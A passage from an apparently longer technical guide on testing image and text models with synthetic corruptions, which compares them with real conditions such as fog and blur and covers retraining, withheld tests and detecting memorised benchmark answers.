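Suppose models with 80% accuracy on the ordinary set usually get 70% on the changed one, and models with 90% usually get 82%. A model that goes from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that goes from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points, although its accuracy on the changed set is slightly higher than the first model's.

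Taori and colleagues then asked whether models with high effective robustness on corrupted images also have it on unmodified photographs from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation with robustness on unmodified photographs was only 0.24 for the average over image corruptions and −0.05 for deliberate attacks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on the newly collected datasets better than others, but none predicted them consistently across all the natural changes. Training models on brightness or blur also didn't make them substantially more robust to the new datasets.

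This is good evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence about fog, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs and there is no obvious reason why coping with artificial fog should help with them. Taori and colleagues say their averages don't rule out a link between a particular corruption and a particular real condition.

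Ordinary accuracy also predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among the standard models. A tester checking whether artificial fog ranks classifiers correctly should therefore compare its ranking with the one from clear photographs. If both predict the ranking in real fog equally well, the artificial fog hasn't improved the prediction, though it may still show how far accuracy falls.

### Artificial and real blur

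In reply, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic blur with real blur. The researchers searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. They then compared models' errors on these pictures with their average errors on the four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C. The table shows some of these error rates, in percent. Every network except the first had extra training of some kind.

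| Model | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With training on a larger dataset | 59 | 54.8 |
| With AugMix, which mixes simple image changes | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment, which distorts images through altered networks | 55 | 54.2 |
| With AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 |
| With training against attacks | 74 | 71.6 |

Models rank nearly the same on artificial and real blur. Only models with very similar scores swap places, and differences that small mean little with 1,000 pictures. However, AugMix and DeepAugment together lower the error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur, so the artificial test can overstate how much a method helps in practice.

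ResNet-50's error is about six points higher on artificial blur than on real blur, but the best model's is about seven points lower, so no fixed correction can convert one error rate into the other. Some of this difference may be due to the pictures, because Flickr photographs that people call "blurry" needn't show the same objects, or the same strength of blur, as ImageNet-C images.

The gains also didn't carry over to other kinds of change, such as a change of country. A shopfront classifier trained on pictures from North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. With DeepAugment, the error rate in France was 59.1%. French shops differ in architecture and design, and training on distorted pictures, as DeepAugment does, doesn't prepare a model for those differences.

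Hendrycks and colleagues tested only one real corruption, blur, and had no photographs of real fog or snow, so "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks is too strong a description of their results. But their findings conflict less with those of Taori and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues found that performance on artificial corruptions in general predicts little about performance on new photographs in general, while Hendrycks and colleagues found that models rank much the same on artificial blur as on real blur. We would expect both results if a transformation helps to predict performance only in the conditions it resembles.

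### Which mix of corruptions predicts best

Sometimes a tester doesn't know what conditions a model will meet. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, studied how to choose a set of corruptions for this case. They measured which of 40 corruptions overlap, meaning that training on one also makes a model more robust to the other. Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap gave six categories. Five have a visible theme (shifts in position and shape, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, and colour), and the sixth is a mixture.

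They then assembled thousands of random sets of corruptions. For each set, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on it and correlated those losses with the same models' losses on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and a collection of hand-drawn sketches. These are the average correlations.

| Categories | Corruptions from each | Total | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
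| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Six corruptions from six categories predict about as well as 12 from four, so covering more categories can partly make up for using fewer corruptions. When Laugros and colleagues kept the total at 12 but distributed the corruptions very unevenly across the categories, the average fell from 0.740 to 0.680. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both averaged between 0.65 and 0.71, but they predicted ImageNetV2 better than the new sets did, and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

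These correlations seem to conflict with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, especially since ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 have a correlation of at least 0.85 here. Much of the difference is probably because Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Their models range from the small ResNet-18 to far larger networks trained on much more data, so part of the correlation may again arise because better models do better on every test. The comparison between sets of corruptions is still useful, because every set was tested on the same models.

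If the condition is known, simulating it well is more useful than applying a broad mix of corruptions. A company worried about fog, for example, learns more from good artificial fog than from 18 corruptions, most of which are unrelated to fog.

### Real fog, real rain and real typing errors

The most direct evidence would come from running many models on artificial and real fog and comparing the scores, as with blur. Recent work has instead mostly tested whether training on artificial fog helps models in real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) trained detectors on clear images and on artificially fogged ones, then tested them on real foggy scenes. The detector trained on clear images did marginally better. The study suggests that errors in the estimated distances and other artefacts of the fog program may explain this result.

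A detector trained on a program's simulated fog would presumably do well on a test that uses the same program. The test could then rank it above the detector trained on clear weather, even though the clear-weather detector would do better in real fog. A tester should avoid using the same fog program for training and testing, or at least check the ranking on images of real fog.

Other results are more favourable. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding physically based fog to lidar data improved detection in real fog. In the experiment on Foggy Cityscapes described earlier, more careful repair of the distances also gave slightly better results on real foggy photographs. The quality of the simulated fog apparently affects whether results carry over to real fog, so success with one fog program doesn't show that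 another will work. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, comes with the warning that results on it need validating on real measurements before anyone applies them to real fog.

Rain and night are harder to judge this way because they change more than visibility. Wet roads reflect headlights, and drivers behave differently after dark. For noise in speech, the Aurora series includes both speech mixed with noise and realistic recordings, but a fair comparison would need the same speakers and words in both.

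For text, Taori and colleagues mention a study in which Belinkov and Bisk compared one-word changes made by a program with natural ones. Robustness to one kind carried over to the other only to a limited extent, which is a reason to collect real typing errors before writing a function that makes them. Customers often type on phones, where autocorrect can replace a misspelt word with a different, correctly spelt one. A function that swaps neighbouring letters never does this.

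Accuracy on ordinary data may also predict accuracy in the real condition less well for text than for images. Hendrycks and colleagues describe earlier work on language models in which ordinary accuracy didn't straightforwardly predict accuracy on texts with naturally occurring differences. If so, a good transformed test is more useful for text than for images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

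Suppose the company has thousands of unlabelled photographs from foggy drives. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) uses transformed datasets to estimate a classifier's accuracy on such a collection. The method relies on a second task, predicting how far a picture has been rotated, which needs no human labelling. A program turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and checks the network's guess against the angle it used.

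1. Train one network to do both tasks, naming the object and guessing the angle.
2. Make several hundred transformed versions of a labelled test set. Deng and colleagues used 75 sets with the ImageNet-C corruptions and 425 with three random changes each.
3. Measure the accuracy on both tasks for every set. Each set gives one point on a chart.
4. Fit a straight line through the points:

$$a_{\text{object}} = w_1\,a_{\text{angle}} + w_0.$$

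5. Rotate the unlabelled real pictures, measure how often the network guesses the angle correctly, and read the estimated accuracy off the line.

For the road signs, the line might be $a_{\text{object}} = 0.8\,a_{\text{angle}} + 0.23$ (invented numbers). If the network guesses 80% of the angles correctly in real fog, the estimate of $a_{\text{object}}$ is 87%.

The points lay close to a line in all the experiments, with correlations above 0.88, and about 200 sets were enough for a stable fit. But those points came from transformed sets, and the line is useful only if real data follow it too. Deng and colleagues checked whether they do on six real test sets.

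| Trained on | Real test set | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | SVHN (house numbers) | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| MNIST | USPS (handwritten digits) | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.2% | 91.9% |
| COCO | Caltech | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.8% | 91.0% |

Most estimates are within four points, but the one for USPS is 12 points too low, and the tester couldn't have detected this error using the method. A simpler approach counts an answer as correct if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. With the best of four thresholds, it was more accurate than the line on the three COCO test sets, with a typical error of 0.4 points instead of 2.7. The same threshold had a typical error of 18 points on the digits, and a tester without labels can't tell which threshold to use.

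The method also fails when pictures look the same after rotation, as Deng and colleagues note for balls. Some road signs have this problem too. For example, a tightly cropped "no entry" sign, a red disc with a white bar, looks identical upside down. Since the network has to learn both tasks together, a tester can't apply the method to a finished commercial model. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) describes an earlier version that avoids the second task. It summarises each transformed set by statistics such as the average of its image features, and learns to predict accuracy from those.

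Deng and colleagues suggest that a small number of labelled images could help adjust the estimate. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) covers a similar case, where people have labelled a few items and other models have labelled many more. A simple way to combine the two sets of labels is to measure the error from using the model's labels on items that people have also labelled, then correct for it. Suppose the classifier agrees with a labelling model on 84% of 5,000 foggy photographs. On 200 that people have also labelled, it agrees with the labelling model on 85% and with the people on 89%. The model's labels therefore understate the classifier's accuracy by four points, and the corrected estimate is 88%. The more often the two kinds of label agree on the classifier's mistakes, the more precise this estimate is compared with one from the 200 alone.

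### A check with 200 real photographs

A small labelled sample from the real condition is the most reliable way to check a transformed test, provided nobody chooses the pictures by how hard they look. ImageNet-A shows the problem with selecting for difficulty, because it consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. According to Taori and colleagues, weaker models scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Scores on the set therefore reflect the model used to select it more than the difficulty of the photographs.

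Less obvious choices in how real data is collected can also affect the comparison. Early evaluations found that models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a later study traced much of this drop to biases in how the new images were selected, and that reweighting reduced the drop to 3.6 points. If results on a real sample and a transformed test disagree, the cause may be a bias in the real sample.

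For the road signs, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Fix a rule for choosing signs, such as the first sign after every tenth minute of driving, and follow it on many foggy drives. Take one photograph of each sign.
2. Record the visibility and the distance to the sign.
3. Return on a clear day and photograph each sign from the same spot. This supplies a trustworthy label and a clear twin.
4. Add artificial fog to the clear twin at the recorded visibility.
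5. Run the classifier on the clear, artificially fogged and really fogged versions.

Both foggy versions then show the same signs, so a different mix of content can't explain a difference in scores. If a second visit is impossible, the tester can label each sign from a later frame taken closer to it, and reweight the existing fogged set to match the sample's distances and visibilities.

Suppose the results for 200 signs are these (again invented).

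| | Right in real fog | Wrong in real fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in artificial fog | 159 | 21 | 180 |
| Wrong in artificial fog | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Accuracy is 90% in artificial fog and 82% in real fog. With the paired formula from the previous section, the 95% interval for the difference is 3 to 13 points, so the artificial fog is too easy. Most of the errors it causes also occur in real fog. The two sets of errors have 15 signs in common, and would have about four if they were unrelated.

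Two hundred signs are usually too few to check the ranking of similar models. If two classifiers get different results on 24 of the signs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.4 points. That is small enough to confirm a gap of ten points, but the tester would need about 1,150 signs to confirm a gap of two. The tester should also rank the classifiers by their scores on the clear twins, to see whether scores on the artificial fog predict the real order better than the clear scores do.

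When the scores disagree, the tester should first recheck the labels and the recorded visibility, then look at the 21 signs that the classifier misread only in real fog. If 12 of them show droplets on the lens, the artificial fog may be accurate and the test needs a second function that adds droplets. Thickening the artificial fog until the score falls to 82% would be a mistake. The accuracy would then match, but the classifier would fail on distant signs that it can read in real fog, and the images would still lack droplets.

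After changing the program, the tester needs to check it on other real photographs, since a program adjusted to fit 200 pictures will agree with them. The tester can use half of the sample to find faults and keep the other half for the check. If the scores then agree, the claim should be no more precise than the sample allows. With 100 signs and a similar share of differing results, the program could still be wrong by about seven points in either direction, and the check covers only the kinds of fog in the sample.

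If the two results still disagree and nobody can explain why, the tester should report the accuracy measured in real fog, 82% with an interval of about 76 to 87%, as the estimate for foggy driving. Developers can still study failures on the 1,000 fogged photographs, once somebody has confirmed that the same failures occur in real fog.

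## Retraining on failures and keeping the test unseen

Once a developer knows that the road-sign classifier misreads signs in fog, the obvious remedy is to train it on foggy photographs, which the fog program can generate in any quantity. Retraining often works, but it also changes what the test measures. A better score may now mean only that the classifier has learned to handle the fog this program makes.

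### A repair cycle for a racing car

Programmers repair ordinary software by editing the faulty lines. Nobody can repair a neural network by editing its weights by hand, so the developer has to retrain it. In their work on the autonomous racing car, Zhu and colleagues organise this as a cycle of four steps:

1. *Assumption*: look through the items that the model got wrong and guess which scenario they share.
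2. *Diagnosis*: test the model on more items from that scenario and check statistically that it really is weaker there.
3. *Treatment*: continue training the existing model on items from the weak scenario, mixed with a random part of the original training data.
4. *Evaluation*: test the new model on the treated scenario and on all the others, and start the next cycle from the remaining failures.

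Step 3 includes the original data to guard against *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. Step 4 checks whether forgetting has occurred anyway.

The car competes on tracks marked with yellow cones on one side, blue cones on the other and orange cones at places such as the finish line. A small YOLOv5 network, which the racing team had trained on 644 photographs, finds the cones in the camera image. On 100 test photographs, 93.0% of the cones it reported were correct, and it found 92.1% of the cones present. Its *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines both kinds of error, was 90.1%.

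Many of the errors occurred in poor light or bad weather, so Zhu and colleagues wrote seven transformation functions and applied each to all 100 test photographs. They deleted the labels of cones that a person could no longer see. The network's mAP on the 700 new images was 87.9%. They then retrained the network on transformed copies of a random 10% of the training photographs, plus another 10% left unaltered.

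| Scenario | Change in mAP after retraining (points) |
|---|---|
| Bright light | +6.7 |
| Fog | +2.0 |
| Rain | +1.9 |
| Lens flare | +1.4 |
| Darkness | +0.6 |
| Water on the lens | −0.3 |
| Speed blur | −1.0 |

The average gain was 1.6 points, but 0.8 if bright light is excluded. With only 100 source photographs, changes of a point or so could easily be due to chance.

The remaining failures suggested that the network was also weak at detecting orange cones. Only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training data were orange, compared with 96 of the 520 in the test data. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote a function that recolours blue cones orange. They trained five versions of the network, with recoloured images amounting to 10–50% of the original training set. The 30% version did best and raised the mAP on orange cones from 50.1% to 65.8%.

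It also beat a version trained on 145 new photographs of real orange cones, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that synthetic training data can be as good as natural data. The comparison favours the recoloured images, though, because it sets the best of five versions trained with them against a single version trained with real cones. The winning version also had about 190 recoloured images, which would contain some 700 orange cones if the function recoloured every blue one.

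The orange-cone repair is still better evidence than the weather repair. The same seven functions produced the weather images for both retraining and testing, so the network could have improved by learning the peculiarities of those functions. The test cones really were orange, so what the network learned from recoloured cones must have carried over to real ones. In both cycles, however, the same 100 photographs were used to find the weakness and measure the repair, and in the second cycle they were also used to pick the best version. A new set of photographs would give a fairer measurement.

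### Learning the transformation instead of the condition

The detector described in the previous section did no better in real fog after training on artificial fog. The retrained road-sign classifier could fail in the same way if it has learned only the cloud patterns the program draws. The usual precaution is to forbid training on the functions used in the test, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this is not enough.

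One study trained networks on small photographs with simple alterations, sometimes laying several altered copies of a picture on top of each other. None of the alterations was motion blur, but networks trained on shifted or rotated copies handled it much better than a network trained on clean pictures. Colour changes didn't help. Shifts probably helped because overlaid shifted copies of a picture look like a blurred one.

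To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues pass pictures through a trained network and record its internal representation $\phi$. A transformation $t$ is then described by the average change it causes:

$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\big].$$

The distance between a set $A$ of training alterations and a test corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the *nearest* training alteration:

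$$d = \min_{a \in A}\;\big\lVert F(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[F(c)]\big\rVert.$$

They use the nearest one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

They then trained networks with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. But the measure worked poorly for brightness, and it didn't predict how well a training method called AutoAugment would do in fog.

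If methods succeed because their alterations resemble the test's corruptions, they should do worse on a test with different ones. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on the new test as on ImageNet-C, and fixed this procedure before looking at any special training method's results. The table gives error rates in percent.

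| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Advantage over ordinary training, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 → 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while methods that use a wider range of alterations kept more than half. The result also depends on which corruptions the new set includes. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

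The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, since the ordinary network did about equally well on both sets. Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust models that don't rely mainly on altered training images. Three made fewer errors on the new set, one did about the same, and one did a point worse.

They conclude that developers should split transformations into training, validation and test sets, as they do with photographs. The four extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for development are too similar to its 15 test corruptions to reveal the problem.

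### Withholding parts of a text test

The same question arises for language models tested with CheckList. A developer whose model fails the tests on negation will want to train it on similar sentences. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) introduced BELUGA, a method for measuring what such training achieves beyond the tests it covers.

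The BELUGA experiments used the CheckList tests for three tasks and the language model BERT, which is small and old by current standards. Each task's tests are grouped into narrow *functionalities*, such as recognising that a negated positive statement is negative, and these into broader classes, such as negation. BELUGA trains a model on most of a task's tests and evaluates it on a withheld functionality, class or type of test (minimum functionality, invariance or directional expectation). It repeats this until each part has been withheld once.

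A model should also keep its performance on ordinary data, so BELUGA combines the average pass rate $s_T$ with the ordinary score $s$ in a harmonic mean:

$$G = \frac{2\,s_T\,s}{s_T + s}.$$

A model that passes every CheckList test but gets only 20% of the ordinary items right has a $G$ of 33%. These are the averages over the training methods, in percent.

| Withheld from training | Judging sentiment | Spotting duplicate questions | Answering questions about a text |
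|---|---|---|---|
| One functionality | 86.0 | 75.0 | 49.2 |
| One class | 78.2 | 72.2 | 46.7 |
| One type of test | 69.5 | 71.6 | 43.5 |

Scores were even higher when the training data covered every functionality and only the individual test sentences were new. Randomly splitting the test sentences would therefore have made the training look more useful than it was.

Withholding a single functionality can also make a model look worse than it would without the extra training. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes meaning if you swap the names. CheckList tests both patterns. A model trained on only one can learn that swapped names always mean "duplicate" (or never do) and get the other wrong. Models had a better chance of getting the withheld patterns right when BELUGA withheld both.

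Some models learned to pass the tests without doing the task. After training on only invariance and directional tests, one sentiment model called 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were negative. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, and training had pushed this one towards doing so. Some question-answering models scored almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests but answered ordinary questions with the first word of the text or a full stop.

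Mixing in ordinary data largely prevented this, which supports the recipe used for the racing car. The average score on the ordinary test sets was 67.5% when the last stage of training used only CheckList items, and 88.0% when training began with ordinary data and then used a mixture of the two. Even so, Luz de Araujo and Roth don't yet recommend training on behavioural tests.

### When the training data already contain the corruption

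A model can learn a test's corruptions without anybody intending it. ImageNet's training photographs contained little heavy noise or blur, so ImageNet-C tested models on corruptions they had rarely seen. Many later models learned from web collections such as LAION-400M, whose hundreds of millions of captioned pictures include blurred, grainy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures similar to the test's.

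How much this matters depends on the claim. A company that wants its classifier to read signs in fog should want it trained on thousands of foggy pictures. But its score in fog is then weak evidence of how well it would handle a condition that wasn't in its training data.

To test the latter, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

- *Mosaic* rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour.
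- *Glitched* shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- *Vertical lines* redraws it in short line segments.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- *Stickers* covers it with patches of other photographs.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C has 273 source pictures for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. With five intensities of each distortion, that makes 131,040 images. Nineteen people took a version of the test in a laboratory, where they saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. Guessing would give about 6%.

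| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

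The best model beat the best person overall, though not on every distortion. But a correct answer doesn't always mean that the model recognised the object. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. It may be reasonable to guess "bird" from patches of sky, but a car shouldn't guess a speed limit from the surrounding houses.

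Li and colleagues also treat the low scores as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. This argument is weak because any distortion gives low scores if it is strong enough, and they set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized model could only guess. Their comparison of image features is more direct evidence. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

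To check that the test was solvable, Li and colleagues retrained ViT-H on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and hardly changed on clean pictures. The distorted pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The experiment also shows how easily a developer could spoil the benchmark by training on it, and Li and colleagues ask that nobody do so except for analysis.

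Methods that adapt a model during the test make "unseen" harder to define. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, estimate how a stream of unlabelled test images has shifted a model's internal features, then subtract the shift. On ImageNet-C, adding this correction to an existing adaptation method, COME, raised its overall score by 4.7%, to 68.4%. A model corrected this way can adjust to the distortion before classifying most of the images. The test is still fair if the finished system will adapt in the same way.

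An old corruption may still be worth using, so a tester has to check each one separately. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) used 49 kinds of alteration to test models from four families that answer questions about images. Mild frosted-glass blur, which dates back to ImageNet-C, lowered accuracy on one benchmark by about eight points on average. Resampling and geometric distortions such as elastic stretching, also an ImageNet-C corruption, lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 points.

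### Using fresh variants to detect memorised answers

Fresh variants of a public benchmark can also reveal that a model has memorised the original answers, because a model that relied on memory should score lower on the variants. These can be reworded questions or, as in GSM-Symbolic, arithmetic problems with new numbers.

But the score also falls if the new versions are harder, since the numbers may be more awkward or the rewording less clear. The tester can't separate these explanations using the drop alone, so they also apply the same transformation to a control set of comparable, unpublished questions. Suppose each set has 1,000 questions and a model gets these invented results.

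| | Original questions | Variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Unpublished questions | 84% | 79% | 5 points |

The model can't have memorised the unpublished questions, so their five-point drop estimates how much harder the transformation makes a question. The other seven points are evidence of memorisation:

$$(90 - 78) - (84 - 79) = 7.$$

To find the uncertainty, suppose the model lost 150 right answers and gained 30 on the published set, and lost 90 and gained 40 on the unpublished one. The paired formula gives standard errors of 1.3 and 1.1 points for the two drops. The sets are independent, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.1^2} = 1.7$ points, and the 95% interval is about 3.6 to 10.4 points.

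This works only if the two sets are alike in topic, style and difficulty. If the published questions were harder to reword clearly, accuracy on them would drop more even without any memorisation. Writing both sets at the same time and choosing at random which to publish would solve this, but it is too late to do that for most existing benchmarks.

An alternative control is a model whose training data predate the benchmark. If the old model scores equally well on originals and variants but a new one scores much better on the originals, memorisation is a likely explanation. Mintun and colleagues similarly used an ordinary network to match their new corruptions to ImageNet-C. Comparing old and new models is less reliable if the old one is much weaker, because a question it can't answer in any version doesn't show which version is harder.

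Wrong answers can provide further evidence of memorisation. If the transformation changes a question's answer from 31 to 42, a model that keeps answering 31 is probably recalling the original. It could also have overlooked the changed number, and the unpublished set again shows how often that happens. A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has memorised nothing, particularly if the transformation only rewords the question, because the model may recognise the question and recall an answer that is still correct.

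### Withholding and renewing tests

Keeping something secret protects a test only against certain kinds of practice.

| Kept private | Prevents | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source items | Memorising their content and answers | Training on the same functions |
| Random settings | Memorising particular transformed items | Memorising public source items; training on the same functions |
| One function | Training on that exact transformation | Training on a similar one |
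| A whole family of functions | Training on anything similar, if nobody else uses that family | Meeting the condition by chance in web data |

For the road signs, the company could use its existing fog program for training and have somebody else write a second one for testing, with new photographs as source items. This would show whether the retraining works for fog that looks different. The company could also withhold from training every function that imitates dirt or water on the lens, to see whether training on fog helps with anything else. If the classifier fails on droplets, its developers will want to train on them too, and the tester will then have to withhold something new.

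When developers test several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if nobody trained on the test. Suppose five retrained versions are equally good, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.1 points. The highest score will then be about 1.3 points too high on average. Developers should choose between versions on one set of items and measure the chosen version on another.

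Keeping a test secret makes it harder for others to check the results. *Back to Source* (2026) applies LAION-C's functions to other datasets and records what is needed to repeat this, including a fixed random seed, the default settings and the 5,000 pictures that supply the mosaic tiles and stickers. Anyone can use these to rebuild the same images, including developers who could then train on them. One compromise is to publish the code with a practice set made from a public seed, score models on a set made from a secret seed, and release the secret set when it is retired. This protects the individual items but not the functions, so if a family of transformations is withheld from training, its code also has to stay private while the test is in use.

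Each release should have a version number that covers the functions, their settings and the software libraries they use. If any of these changes, the tester should rerun the older models before comparing scores.

A tester with access to the training data can decide when to replace a function by searching the data for similar items, as Li and colleagues did. A tester without access can write a new function for the same condition and adjust its severity until an older model makes as many errors on it as on the old one. If newer models do clearly better on the old function, they have probably learned it and it is time to switch. The old function is still useful for checking that a later version of the model hasn't lost an ability an earlier one had.
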